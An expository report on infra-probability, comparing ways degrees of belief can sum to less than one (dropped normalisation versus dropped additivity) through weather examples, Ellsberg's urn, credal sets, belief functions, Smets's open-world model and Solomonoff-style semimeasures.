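# Infra-probability: credences that sum to less than one

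## What do Kolmogorov's axioms require of a degree of belief?

Infra-probability is an informal name for a way of representing uncertain belief in which a person's degrees of belief in exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, may add up to less than one. In ordinary probability theory they must add up to exactly one. For example, if a coin has to land heads or tails, the probabilities of heads and tails add up to one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the corresponding technical object, the infradistribution, in 2020 as a generalisation of the probability distribution.

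### The axioms

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the rules of the standard theory in German in 1933. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation, proceeds as a geometer does: he names the basic objects, states the axioms that govern them and derives the rest without asking what the objects stand for. He starts from a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. An event is any collection of outcomes. If tomorrow at noon must be dry, rainy or snowy, then "rain or snow" is an event with two outcomes in it. A probability function P attaches a number to each event, and in the modern arrangement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) follows, it must meet three conditions:

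1. Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. Normalisation: P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the whole space of outcomes.
3. Additivity: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no outcome in common. Countable additivity extends this to infinite sequences of exclusive events.

A credence is a degree of belief written as a number, normally from 0 to 1. To see how the three axioms differ, suppose that four people each write down a credence for every event about tomorrow's weather.

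| Event | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| rain | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| snow | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| dry or rain | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| dry or snow | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| rain or snow | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dry, rain or snow | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Ann satisfies every axiom. Ben's numbers add correctly and total 1, but his −0.1 for snow breaks non-negativity. As a result, he gives 1.1 to "dry or rain", and less to "dry or snow" than to "dry" alone. Carla's numbers also add correctly, but she breaks normalisation by giving only 0.9 to "dry, rain or snow". Dev gives that event 1 but breaks additivity, because "dry or rain" and "snow" exclude each other and cover every possibility, yet his numbers for them sum to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

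Carla and Dev agree on every event but the last. Their credences in dry, rain and snow total 0.9, so the phrase "credences that sum to less than one" fits them both, but Carla has given up normalisation and Dev has given up additivity. Carla can divide all her numbers by 0.9 to get an ordinary probability function. Rescaling can't do this for Dev, because his credences in the parts would still sum to less than his credence in the whole. Additivity has more content than non-negativity and normalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats as largely matters of convention (one could as well measure belief from 0 to 100), with the reservation that having any maximum at all is a real assumption, since length and volume have none.

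An event and its opposite exclude each other and exhaust the space, so normalisation and additivity together require that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If Ann's credence in a dry day is 0.5, her credence in a day that is not dry must also be 0.5. Dev's credences of 0.4 in dry and 0.5 in not dry break this rule, because they leave 0.1 unassigned.

With three outcomes, countable additivity requires nothing beyond ordinary additivity. Kolmogorov adds it through an axiom of continuity, which says that if each event in a sequence contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities must tend to 0. Given ordinary additivity, this axiom is equivalent to countable additivity. It forbids, for instance, spreading credence evenly over all the positive whole numbers. The numbers can't all get the same positive credence, however small, because enough of them would total more than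 1. Each number must then get 0, but the zeros add up to 0, and the whole space must have credence 1. This violates the continuity axiom because the event "the number is larger than n" has credence 1 for every n, although no number is larger than every n.

Kolmogorov wrote that observation only ever yields finite spaces, so this axiom has almost no identifiable empirical meaning. He adopted it as an arbitrary restriction that researchers had found expedient. Bruno de Finetti, a leading advocate of interpreting probability as belief, opposed it.

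### Expectation

Probabilities guide decisions through expectations. Take a market stall that earns 100 on a dry day, 40 in rain and nothing in snow. Its expected earnings are the average of the three amounts, each weighted by its probability:

E(f) = Σ P(ω) f(ω), with the sum running over the outcomes ω.

Ann's expectation is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 62. Because her weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the result always lies between the worst payoff and the best. Probability is a special case of expectation, since the probability of an event equals the expectation of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

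Expectation is linear, meaning that E(af + bg) = aE(f) + bE(g) for any payoffs f and g and any constants a and b. Ann can therefore value two stalls separately and add the results. Suppose a second stall sells umbrellas and earns 0 on a dry day, 50 in rain and 20 in snow. Ann expects 19 from it. The two stalls together earn 100, 90 or 20, so her expectation for the pair is 50 + 27 + 4 = 81, which is the sum of 62 for the first stall and 19 for the second.

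She owes this convenience to additivity. Consider a payment of 10 that arrives whatever the weather. It can be valued as a single ticket on the whole space, at 10 × P(Ω), or as a bundle of tickets that pay 10 on dry, 10 on rain and 10 on snow. Additivity guarantees the same answer both ways. The general proof for finitely many outcomes works the same way. One divides the space into pieces on which both payoffs are constant and adds term by term, and additivity ensures that the division doesn't change the value.

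Suppose Carla and Dev value each ticket at its prize multiplied by their credence that it will pay. Carla values the certain 10 at 9 and the separate tickets at 4, 3 and 2, which also total 9. Her valuations are odd, since she marks down a sure thing, but they are linear. Dev values the certain 10 at 10 and the separate tickets at 9 in total. No linear rule can value the bundle at more than the sum of its parts, as he does.

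### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

The axioms govern credences at one moment. For learning, the standard theory defines the probability of B given A as

P(B | A) = P(A ∩ B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

Suppose Ann learns for certain that it will not snow. Her credence in a dry day becomes 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and her credence in rain becomes 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this change in two steps: set the credence of every excluded possibility to zero, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This keeps the ratio of dry to rain at 5 to 3, because learning that it will not snow is no reason to favour dry over rain. Kolmogorov proves that conditional probabilities also obey all the axioms, so Ann can keep updating in the same way as she gets more evidence.

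Bayes' rule follows from writing P(H ∩ E) in two ways, as P(E) P(H | E) and as P(H) P(E | H). Setting these equal gives

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / P(E).

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The rule uses the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to find the probability of H given E. To calculate the denominator P(E), the total probability of the evidence, one multiplies the prior probability of each of the rival hypotheses by the probability of E under that hypothesis, then adds the products.

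### Markov kernels

The probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis are an example of a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns to each input (here, a hypothesis) a probability distribution over outputs (here, the possible evidence). nLab's *Markov kernel*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics wiki, gives a definition that also covers infinite spaces, where the probability of each output event must vary with the input regularly enough to be integrated. With two inputs and two outputs, a two-by-two table of probabilities fully specifies the kernel.

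| | Dry tomorrow | Wet tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Dry today | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wet today | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row is a probability distribution and sums to 1. The columns need not, and the column for a dry tomorrow sums to 1.2.

If Ann has not looked out of the window and gives credence 0.5 to a dry day today, applying the kernel gives her a credence of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 that tomorrow will be dry. The output is again an ordinary distribution, because each row sums to 1 and the weights used to average them also sum to 1. She can also apply the kernel twice. If today is dry, the probability that the day after tomorrow will be dry is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Kolmogorov writes this as matrix multiplication, and it is the basic formula for what he calls a Markov chain, a sequence of experiments in which only the latest result bears on the next.

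Bayes' rule lets us use the table to infer one day's weather from the next day's. Suppose Ann stays indoors all day and finds the next day wet. The total probability of a wet second day is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the probability that the first day was dry, given that the second was wet, is (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.25.

### From probabilities to credences

Kolmogorov's axioms do not specify what the numbers measure. He had repeated experiments in mind when he explained where the axioms came from. If an event occurs m times in n repetitions of an experiment, its frequency is m/n. Frequencies always satisfy the axioms because they cannot be negative, the whole space "occurs" every time and so has frequency 1, and the frequencies of two mutually exclusive events add up to the frequency of either occurring.

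The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1847 that "degree of probability" ought to mean degree of belief. The subjective interpretation of probability follows him in taking P(A) to be how confident a particular person is that A is true. A person's confidence is not a count of anything, and a person can hold Dev's numbers without breaking any rule of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological studies indicate that people commonly violate the probability calculus in spectacular ways.

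The axioms therefore fail as a description of human belief. Philosophers who defend them for credences defend a norm, called Probabilism, that a rational person's credences at any given time satisfy the axioms. This norm needs an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes someone who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. This is surely a mistake, since six is an even number. But the example only supports the rule that an event should never get less credence than one of its parts, which is weaker than the full set of axioms. Ben breaks this rule when he gives more credence to "dry" than to "dry or snow", but Carla and Dev never break it. Showing that they are irrational takes a stronger argument, and the usual candidates are arguments from bets that guarantee a loss and arguments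 from the accuracy of beliefs.

The axioms do not require credences to fit the evidence. They set the credence in the impossible event at 0 and in the whole space at 1, but do not otherwise fix the starting values. Ann could give snow in July a credence of 0.98 and still satisfy them.

### Theories that relax the axioms

Some writers have doubted that a rational person must have such exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the doubt with the question of whether the right credence that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 is 0.75 or 0.7497, and traces the doubt back at least to the logician George Boole in 1854. The theory of imprecise probability responds by representing a belief with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The smallest probability that any member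 of the set gives to an event can behave as Dev's numbers do. Dempster–Shafer theory uses belief functions, which need not be additive as probability functions must, but obey a weaker family of inequalities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). A semimeasure, a tool from the theory of prediction, assigns numbers to finite strings of symbols and allows the continuations of a string to receive less in total than the string itself. Credal sets are still taught, and Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, covered them along with interval-valued expectations at a school in Munich in July 2026.

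Kosoy and Appel built on the first of these traditions. In August 2020, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, they announced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* an approach to learning and decision for an agent whose environment is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. Sets of probability distributions carried too little information for the kind of updating they wanted, so they enlarged the objects in the sets. The resulting theory, infra-Bayesianism, has counterparts to most of the standard apparatus, which they named with the prefix "infra". An infradistribution is the analogue of a probability distribution, and an infrakernel is the analogue of a Markov kernel. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, credal sets generalize probability distributions, and infradistributions generalize credal sets. The 2020 notation is now out of date, and the theory's inventors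 refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

Kosoy and Appel rescale to 1 after each update, so an infradistribution's total does not fall below 1 as Carla's does, although the prefix "infra", Latin for "below", may suggest it. For the belief state as a whole, they give up additivity, the same axiom that Dev gives up.

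## In what ways can credences sum to less than one?

### Dropping normalisation

Carla's credences in the weather example form a sub-normalised measure, which is a function μ that assigns non-negative numbers to events, is additive over exclusive events and gives the whole space Ω a total mass μ(Ω) of at most 1. Carla's total mass is 0.9, so her missing mass, defined as 1 − μ(Ω), is 0.1. Her credences in any event and its opposite fall short of 1 by that same amount.

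A sub-normalised measure μ with positive total mass m is an ordinary distribution P multiplied by m. Carla's P gives 4/9 to dry, 3/9 to rain and 2/9 to snow, and her m is 0.9. All her expectations shrink by the same factor, since μ(f) = m × E_P(f), so if she values two market stalls with μ, she ranks them as she would with P. The factor matters only when she compares a payoff valued with μ to one that isn't, such as cash in hand. Her numbers would also fit an ordinary distribution that gives probability 0.1 to a fourth kind of weather missing from her list, though missing mass has other interpretations.

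### Ellsberg's urn

Dev gives the whole space credence 1 and drops additivity instead. The usual reason for dropping additivity is a lack of evidence. According to the philosopher Brian Weatherson, the thought behind several theories of this type is that someone with little or no evidence for or against a claim may reasonably have a low degree of belief in both the claim and its denial. Carla can also have low credence in both, but only by lowering her credence that one or the other is true.

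The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. If b of the balls are black, the probabilities of drawing red, black and yellow are 1/3, b/90 and (60 − b)/90, where b could be any whole number from 0 to 60. Suppose a person keeps all 61 distributions instead of choosing one. An event's lower probability, L, is its smallest probability among them, and its upper probability, U, is its largest.

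| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red, black or yellow | 1 | 1 |

The lower probabilities of the three colours total 1/3 and the upper ones total 5/3. Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but "black or yellow" has lower probability 2/3, because the urn could lack either colour but not both. Rescaling the three lower probabilities to sum to one would be absurd, since it would make a person certain of red when two thirds of the balls are some other colour.

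Ellsberg used the urn to study choices between bets. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences if people choose the bet they think is more likely to win. With probabilities r, b and y, the first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The lower probabilities fit both preferences, since red has 1/3 and black has 0, while "black or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3. An agent who chooses the bet with the higher lower probability would therefore choose as these people do.

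Researchers disagree about how much this shows about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pattern is robust among many experimental subjects, but some experiments suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually assume. The entry also reports an objection from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think that subjects apply a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet probably has some advantage. If so, a model with precise probabilities can produce the same choices. The urn is better evidence for the claim that superadditive credences are a sensible way to record what a person knows than for the claim that people have them.

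### Credal sets

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) defines a credal set as a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if P and Q belong to the set, so does every mixture wP + (1 − w)Q with w between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set contains its limit points, so some member attains the smallest probability of each event. The set of 61 distributions for the urn is not convex, but adding all their mixtures gives the credal set of distributions (1/3, t, 2/3 − t), with t anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

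Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* why filling in a credal set with mixtures makes no difference to an agent who goes by worst cases. The expectation of a payoff under a mixture of P and Q lies between its expectations under P and under Q, so adding mixtures never produces a lower minimum. For the same reason, finding the smallest probability of an event over a credal set with finitely many corners only requires checking the corners. The urn's credal set has two corners, the distribution with no black balls and the one with no yellow balls.

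Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities as belief states from the 1970s on, wanted convexity for a different reason. He thought that someone torn between P and Q should not rule out possible resolutions of the conflict, and he counted the weighted averages of P and Q among these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes his reasons as not particularly clear, and points out that an average can destroy an independence on which P and Q agree. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and the tosses are independent under both P and Q, with the probability of heads 0.9 under P and 0.1 under Q. Their equal mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss, but gives two heads a probability of 0.41 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. Making a credal set convex doesn't change its minimum expectations, but it prevents the set from expressing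 the belief that the tosses are independent and the bias is unknown.

Every member of a credal set obeys all of Kolmogorov's axioms. Additivity fails because different members can supply the minimum for different events. If A and B exclude each other, every member P satisfies

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) ≥ L(A) + L(B).

This also holds for the member that makes A ∪ B least probable, so L(A ∪ B) ≥ L(A) + L(B). Lower probabilities are thus superadditive, and reversing the inequality in the same argument shows that upper probabilities are subadditive. Both remain normalised because every member gives the whole space probability 1.

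The upper and lower probabilities are conjugate, meaning that U(A) = 1 − L(not A), because the member that makes A most probable also makes its opposite least probable. For the urn, the upper probability of black is 1 minus the lower probability of "red or yellow", or 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. So U(A) − L(A) is the amount by which L(A) + L(not A) falls short of 1. Carla's shortfall is 0.1 for every event, but for the urn it is 0 for red and 2/3 for black.

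We can think of the width of the interval from L(A) to U(A) as a measure of missing information. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, make this exact by ordering credal sets so that smaller sets are more informative. The set of all distributions is at the bottom, and single distributions, which are ordinary additive probabilities, are at the top. The three authors prove that the map from a credal set to its intervals preserves this order and its limits. Learning that the urn has between 20 and 40 black balls narrows the interval for black from [0, 2/3] to [2/9, 4/9], and learning the exact number narrows it to a single point.

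### Capacities and cores

Superadditivity alone does not guarantee that a person's numbers come from a credal set. The explanation starts with a more general object, the capacity, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s in "Theory of Capacities". On a finite space, a capacity is a function ν with ν(∅) = 0 and ν(Ω) = 1 that never assigns an event a lower value than any of its parts. It need not obey any rule about sums. Dev's credences are a capacity, and so are the lower and upper probabilities for the urn. Carla's credences are not, because her total is 0.9.

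The core of a capacity ν is the set of probability distributions P such that P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. In the urn example, every distribution in the core must give at least 1/3 to red and at least 2/3 to "black or yellow". Red must then get exactly 1/3, and black and yellow can share the remaining 2/3 in any way, so the core is the same as the urn's credal set.

Suppose that Eve gives 0.3 to each of dry, rain and snow, 0.7 to each pair and 1 to all three. Her numbers are superadditive, since 0.3 + 0.3 is less than 0.7 and 0.7 + 0.3 is 1. But in any distribution the probabilities of the three pairs add up to 2, because each outcome belongs to two pairs. A distribution in Eve's core would have to give the pairs a total of at least 2.1, so her core is empty. Her credences in the three kinds of weather total 0.9, as Dev's do, but no set of distributions could produce them. *Unifying Practical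 Uncertainty Representations* (2008) calls any superadditive capacity a lower probability and adds "coherent" if it is the minimum over its core. In this report, only the coherent ones are called lower probabilities.

A stronger condition rules out cases like Eve's. A capacity is convex if

ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B)

for all events A and B, including ones that overlap. A convex capacity has a non-empty core and equals the minimum over it, as *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) explains. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Take two fair coins that may be linked in some unknown way. "The first lands heads" and "the second lands heads" each have lower probability 1/2. "At least one lands heads" also has lower probability 1/2, since the coins might always match, and "both land heads" has 0, since they might always differ.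 The left side of the inequality is 1/2 and the right side is 1, even though these numbers come from a perfectly good credal set.

Replacing a credal set with its lower probabilities can also lose information. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) notes that the core may be larger than the original set. Suppose someone trusts both Ann, who gives dry, rain and snow probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Fay, who gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Every mixture of the two makes rain more probable than snow by exactly 0.1, so a contract that pays 10 in rain and costs 10 in snow has an expectation of 1 under all of them. But the core of the lower probabilities also includes the distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, under which the contract has an expectation of 0.

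Lower expectations do preserve it. The lower expectation L(f) of a payoff f is its smallest expectation over the credal set, and the lower probability of an event is the special case of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. The statistician Peter Walley took lower expectations as basic in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, under the name "lower previsions". Such a rule is coherent if it satisfies three conditions for all payoffs f and g:

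1. L(f) is at least the worst payoff that f can give.
2. L(af) = aL(f) for any constant a ≥ 0.
3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The last of these replaces the additivity of ordinary expectation. Coherent lower previsions are as expressive as credal sets, so it makes no difference mathematically whether one starts from the set or the valuations. It does matter for eliciting beliefs, because a person can say what she would pay for a gamble more easily than she can list a set of distributions.

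### Belief functions

The statistician Arthur Dempster derived lower probabilities another way in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). He starts with an ordinary probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each of its points to a set of points in another. For Ellsberg's urn, the measure gives 1/3 to "the ball is one of the 30", which the mapping sends to {red}, and 2/3 to "the ball is one of the 60", which it sends to {black, yellow}. The lower probability of an event is the probability that the resulting set lies wholly inside it, and the upper probability is the probability that the set overlaps it. These definitions reproduce the whole table for the urn.

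Glenn Shafer turned this into a theory of evidence in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. He coined the term "belief function", according to *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory* (2018), and characterised these functions by axioms. One axiom, which Choquet had called monotonicity of infinite order, extends the convexity inequality from two events to any finite number.

On a finite space, a mass function gives a simpler description. A mass function m assigns non-negative numbers to sets of outcomes, with nothing on the empty set and a total of 1. The belief in an event A is the sum of the masses on all sets that lie inside A:

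Bel(A) = Σ m(B), with the sum running over the sets B ⊆ A.

The plausibility of A is the sum of the masses on all sets that overlap A, and it equals 1 − Bel(not A). For the urn, m({red}) = 1/3 and m({black, yellow}) = 2/3. The belief in black is 0 because neither set lies inside {black}, and its plausibility is 2/3. The masses total 1, but the beliefs in single colours total less because the mass on {black, yellow} supports the pair without supporting either colour on its own. If all the mass lies on single outcomes, the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution. If all the mass lies on the whole space, the mass function represents total ignorance, and *Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2019) calls it vacuous.

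Belief functions are a convenient class of lower probabilities. Each one is the lower probability of some credal set, but some credal sets have lower probabilities that are not belief functions. Suppose a person knows only that none of dry, rain and snow has a probability above 1/2. Each outcome then has lower probability 0, and each pair of outcomes has lower probability 1/2. To match these values, a mass function would have to put 1/2 on each pair, which totals 1.5, so it would need −1/2 on the whole space. Masses cannot be negative, so this lower probability is not a belief function.

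The theory's founders and its later users have disagreed about what the numbers mean, though the mathematics of the urn is compatible with both views. In their foreword to *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007), Dempster and Shafer write that the theory is best regarded as a way of using probability. Philippe Smets considered his version, the transferable belief model, a theory in its own right and not an adaptation of probability. On his view, a belief of 0 in black measures a person's support for black and need not be a bound on some unknown probability.

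An example from Edalat and colleagues shows that credences of this kind can arise even when there is only one distribution and it is not in doubt. A sensor measures a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sensor always reads "high" above 0.6 and never does between 0.1 and 0.6, but below 0.1 a fault may or may not make it read "high". The probability of a definite "high" is 0.4, and the probability of a definite "not high" is 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of the values for which the reading is unknown. In Dempster's terms, these values map to the set {high, not high}, which receives a mass of 0.1.

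### How the two departures are related

Carla and Dev agree on every event except the whole space, and a simple construction explains why. Suppose that Dev trusts a distribution P with weight 1 − ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1, and has no idea what distribution to use for the remaining ε. His credal set consists of all the distributions

(1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution at all.

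Statisticians call such a set ε-contaminated, and *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) is a recent study of this class. To find the lower probability of an event A, one chooses Q to make A as improbable as possible. If A is not the whole space, some outcome lies outside it, and Q can put all its probability there. Then Q(A) = 0, and

L(A) = (1 − ε)P(A).

For the whole space this is impossible, since every Q gives it 1. So L(Ω) = (1 − ε) + ε = 1.

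If ε = 0.1 and P assigns 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 to dry, rain and snow, these formulas yield Dev's numbers, and the sub-normalised measure (1 − ε)P yields Carla's. Their credences differ only on the whole space, to which Carla gives 0.9 and Dev gives 1. Dev's upper probabilities are 0.1 higher than his lower ones for every event except the impossible one and the whole space, so they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for dry, rain and snow. As a mass function, his belief state puts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on the single outcomes and 0.1 on the set of all three.

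The same argument works for payoffs. The worst Q puts all its probability on the outcome with the lowest payoff, so

L(f) = (1 − ε)E_P(f) + ε × min f.

The first term is Carla's valuation, and Dev adds ε times the least that f can pay. In the earlier example, one stall earns 100 on a dry day, 40 on a rainy day and 0 on a snowy day, while the other earns 0, 50 and 20. Each stall can earn nothing, so Dev adds nothing to Carla's valuations of 52 and 19. The two stalls together always earn at least 20. Carla values the pair at 71, the sum of her separate valuations, and Dev adds a tenth of 20 to get 73.

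At ε = 1, P has no effect. Carla's measure is 0 for every event, including the whole space, so it can't be rescaled into a distribution. Dev's lower probability is 0 for every event except the whole space, which still gets 1, so he is certain there will be some weather but has no opinion about what kind.

Ellsberg's urn does not fit this construction for any ε. Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, so (1 − ε)P would have to give 0 to "black or yellow", whose lower probability is 2/3. In an ε-contaminated set, all the mass that does not belong to single outcomes lies on the whole space. For the urn, it lies on {black, yellow}, because the person knows how many balls are not red. No sub-normalised measure can represent this, because additivity would again force the pair to have 0.

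## What does the missing probability stand for?

Suppose someone thinks a coin is fair but gives heads and tails a credence of 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 missing. A bet on the coin pays 10 for heads and 6 for tails, so these two outcomes contribute 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4 to its value. If she assigns the missing 0.2 a payoff of x, the bet is worth 6.4 + 0.2x, so she can't price it until she decides what the missing 0.2 stands for.

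| Meaning of the missing 0.2 | What it pays | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| The process stops: the coin rolls down a drain and nobody pays | 0 | 6.4 |
| Her list left out an outcome | whatever that outcome pays, x | 6.4 + 0.2x |
| She doesn't know whether the mass belongs to heads or tails, and assumes the worst | 6 | 7.6 |
| Her numbers have a defect, which she removes by renormalising | 8, the average of 10 and 6 | 8 |

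If she is offered 7 in cash instead of the bet, she should take it if she thinks the coin may vanish, but bet if she attributes the missing probability to ignorance or rescales her credences. If the cash offer is 7.8, she should bet only if she rescales. An unlisted outcome could change the bet's value a lot. For example, if the coin can land on its edge and that pays 50, the bet is worth 16.4.

The value 7.6 is the lower expectation of the ε-contaminated credal set with ε = 0.2. This set gives the whole space a credence of 1, so someone who treats the missing probability as ignorance keeps normalisation and drops additivity, as Dev does.

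If stopping pays zero, the ranking of options depends on where the zero of the payoff scale lies. Subtracting 10 from every payoff makes the bet pay 0 or −4 and the cash offer −3 instead of 7. The bet's worst-case value falls from 7.6 to −2.4 and its renormalised value from 8 to −2, so both still beat the cash. But its value with stopping at zero goes from 6.4, below the cash, to −1.6, above it. The cash falls by 10 and the bet by only 8, because the missing fifth of the probability still pays zero. Giving stopping an explicit payoff that shifts with the others avoids this. Stopping then pays −10, the bet is worth −3.6, and the cash is again better.

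### Smets's open world

Shafer's belief functions put no mass on the empty set, which is the event that none of the listed outcomes occurs. Smets dropped this rule. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, a conference paper from 1992 that went online in 2013, calls m(∅) a missing mass. The mass on the empty set supports no event, so the belief in the whole space is

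Bel(Ω) = 1 − m(∅).

Smets contrasts a closed world, in which the truth is certainly on the list, with an open world, in which it may not be. People list only the possibilities they can conceive of, and m(∅) corresponds to the belief that they would have given to the rest. Smets agrees that people can't express beliefs about possibilities they have never thought of, but he argues that by drawing up a list they tacitly assume that the truth is on it. Evidence that favours something else then conflicts with this assumption, and m(∅) measures how much.

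Conflict can arise with a complete list too. When Ann learned that it would not snow, the standard rule rescaled her credences in dry and rain to sum to 1. Smets's rule leaves them at 0.5 and 0.3 and moves her 0.2 for snow to the empty set, because she had support for something that turned out to be impossible. *About Updating* (2013) compares the two rules. Smets's rule always gives an answer, while the standard rule fails when the evidence excludes everything the person found plausible.

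Smets says that examples such as this one from Lotfi Zadeh persuaded him to give up normalisation. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies their masses and assigns each product to whatever the two diagnoses have in common. The only diagnosis the doctors share is the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Renormalising turns this into certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Without renormalising, the remaining 0.9999 stays on the empty set, which signals that the doctors contradict each other.

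Smets also gives a formal argument for not rescaling. Suppose a random device selects one of two belief states, each with probability 1/2. Smets requires that averaging the two states and then learning something give the same result as learning it first and then averaging, with the weights still at 1/2. Only the rule without rescaling satisfies this requirement. A Bayesian can reject it, because what she learns may also be evidence about which state the device selected. If one state made snow very likely and the other ruled it out, learning that it won't snow should shift weight to the second. Zadeh's example is a better reason to keep a record of conflict than this argument is.

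*Reasoning with Mass Distributions*, another older paper put online in 2013, argues that mass on the empty set reflects an inconsistency among past observations, not the current situation. On this view one should renormalise, since otherwise the old inconsistency weakens belief in the consistent observations. The dispute may matter little for decisions. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) divides by 1 − m(∅) when converting beliefs into probabilities for betting. Smets would therefore price the coin at 8, as would someone who had renormalised from the start, and use the missing 0.2 only as a sign that the evidence needs another look. The open-world theory remains in use, and *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) presents it to practitioners along with the closed-world theory.

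### Semimeasures

In the theory of prediction, mass goes missing because some computations never produce an answer. The task is to predict the next symbol of a sequence. A semimeasure ν assigns a number to every finite string, subject to two conditions:

1. ν(ε) ≤ 1, where ε is now the empty string.
2. ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa) for every string x, where the sum runs over the symbols a, and xa is x followed by a.

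As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses, ν(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with x, which is different from the probability that x is the whole of it. If both conditions hold with equality, ν is an ordinary probability measure. The semimeasure loss at x is the amount by which the continuations fall short:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa).

If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, the coin gives the start of a semimeasure with ν(ε) = 1 for the empty string ε, ν(0) = ν(1) = 0.4, and a loss of 0.2 at ε. This example shows both departures from Kolmogorov's axioms. Every sequence begins with the empty string, so the whole space has credence 1. Additivity fails because the sequences starting with 0 and those starting with 1 have a total credence of only 0.8. Normalisation fails if we consider only the predictions for the next symbol, which form a sub-normalised measure like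 Carla's.

The best-known semimeasure is the universal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines its value M(x) as the probability that a universal computer prints a string starting with x when fair coin flips supply its program. Each such program of n bits contributes 2⁻ⁿ. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing more. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M has a positive loss.

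M is also a weighted average of hypotheses, namely all the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the defective ones cannot be excluded. Each hypothesis corresponds to a probabilistic program, so a computer can list them all, but no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures. Keeping the larger class also helps meet a goal described in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which is to find a predictor that is universal for a class of predictors and belongs to that class. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that the semimeasures allow this, since the weighted average of the whole class is also a member.

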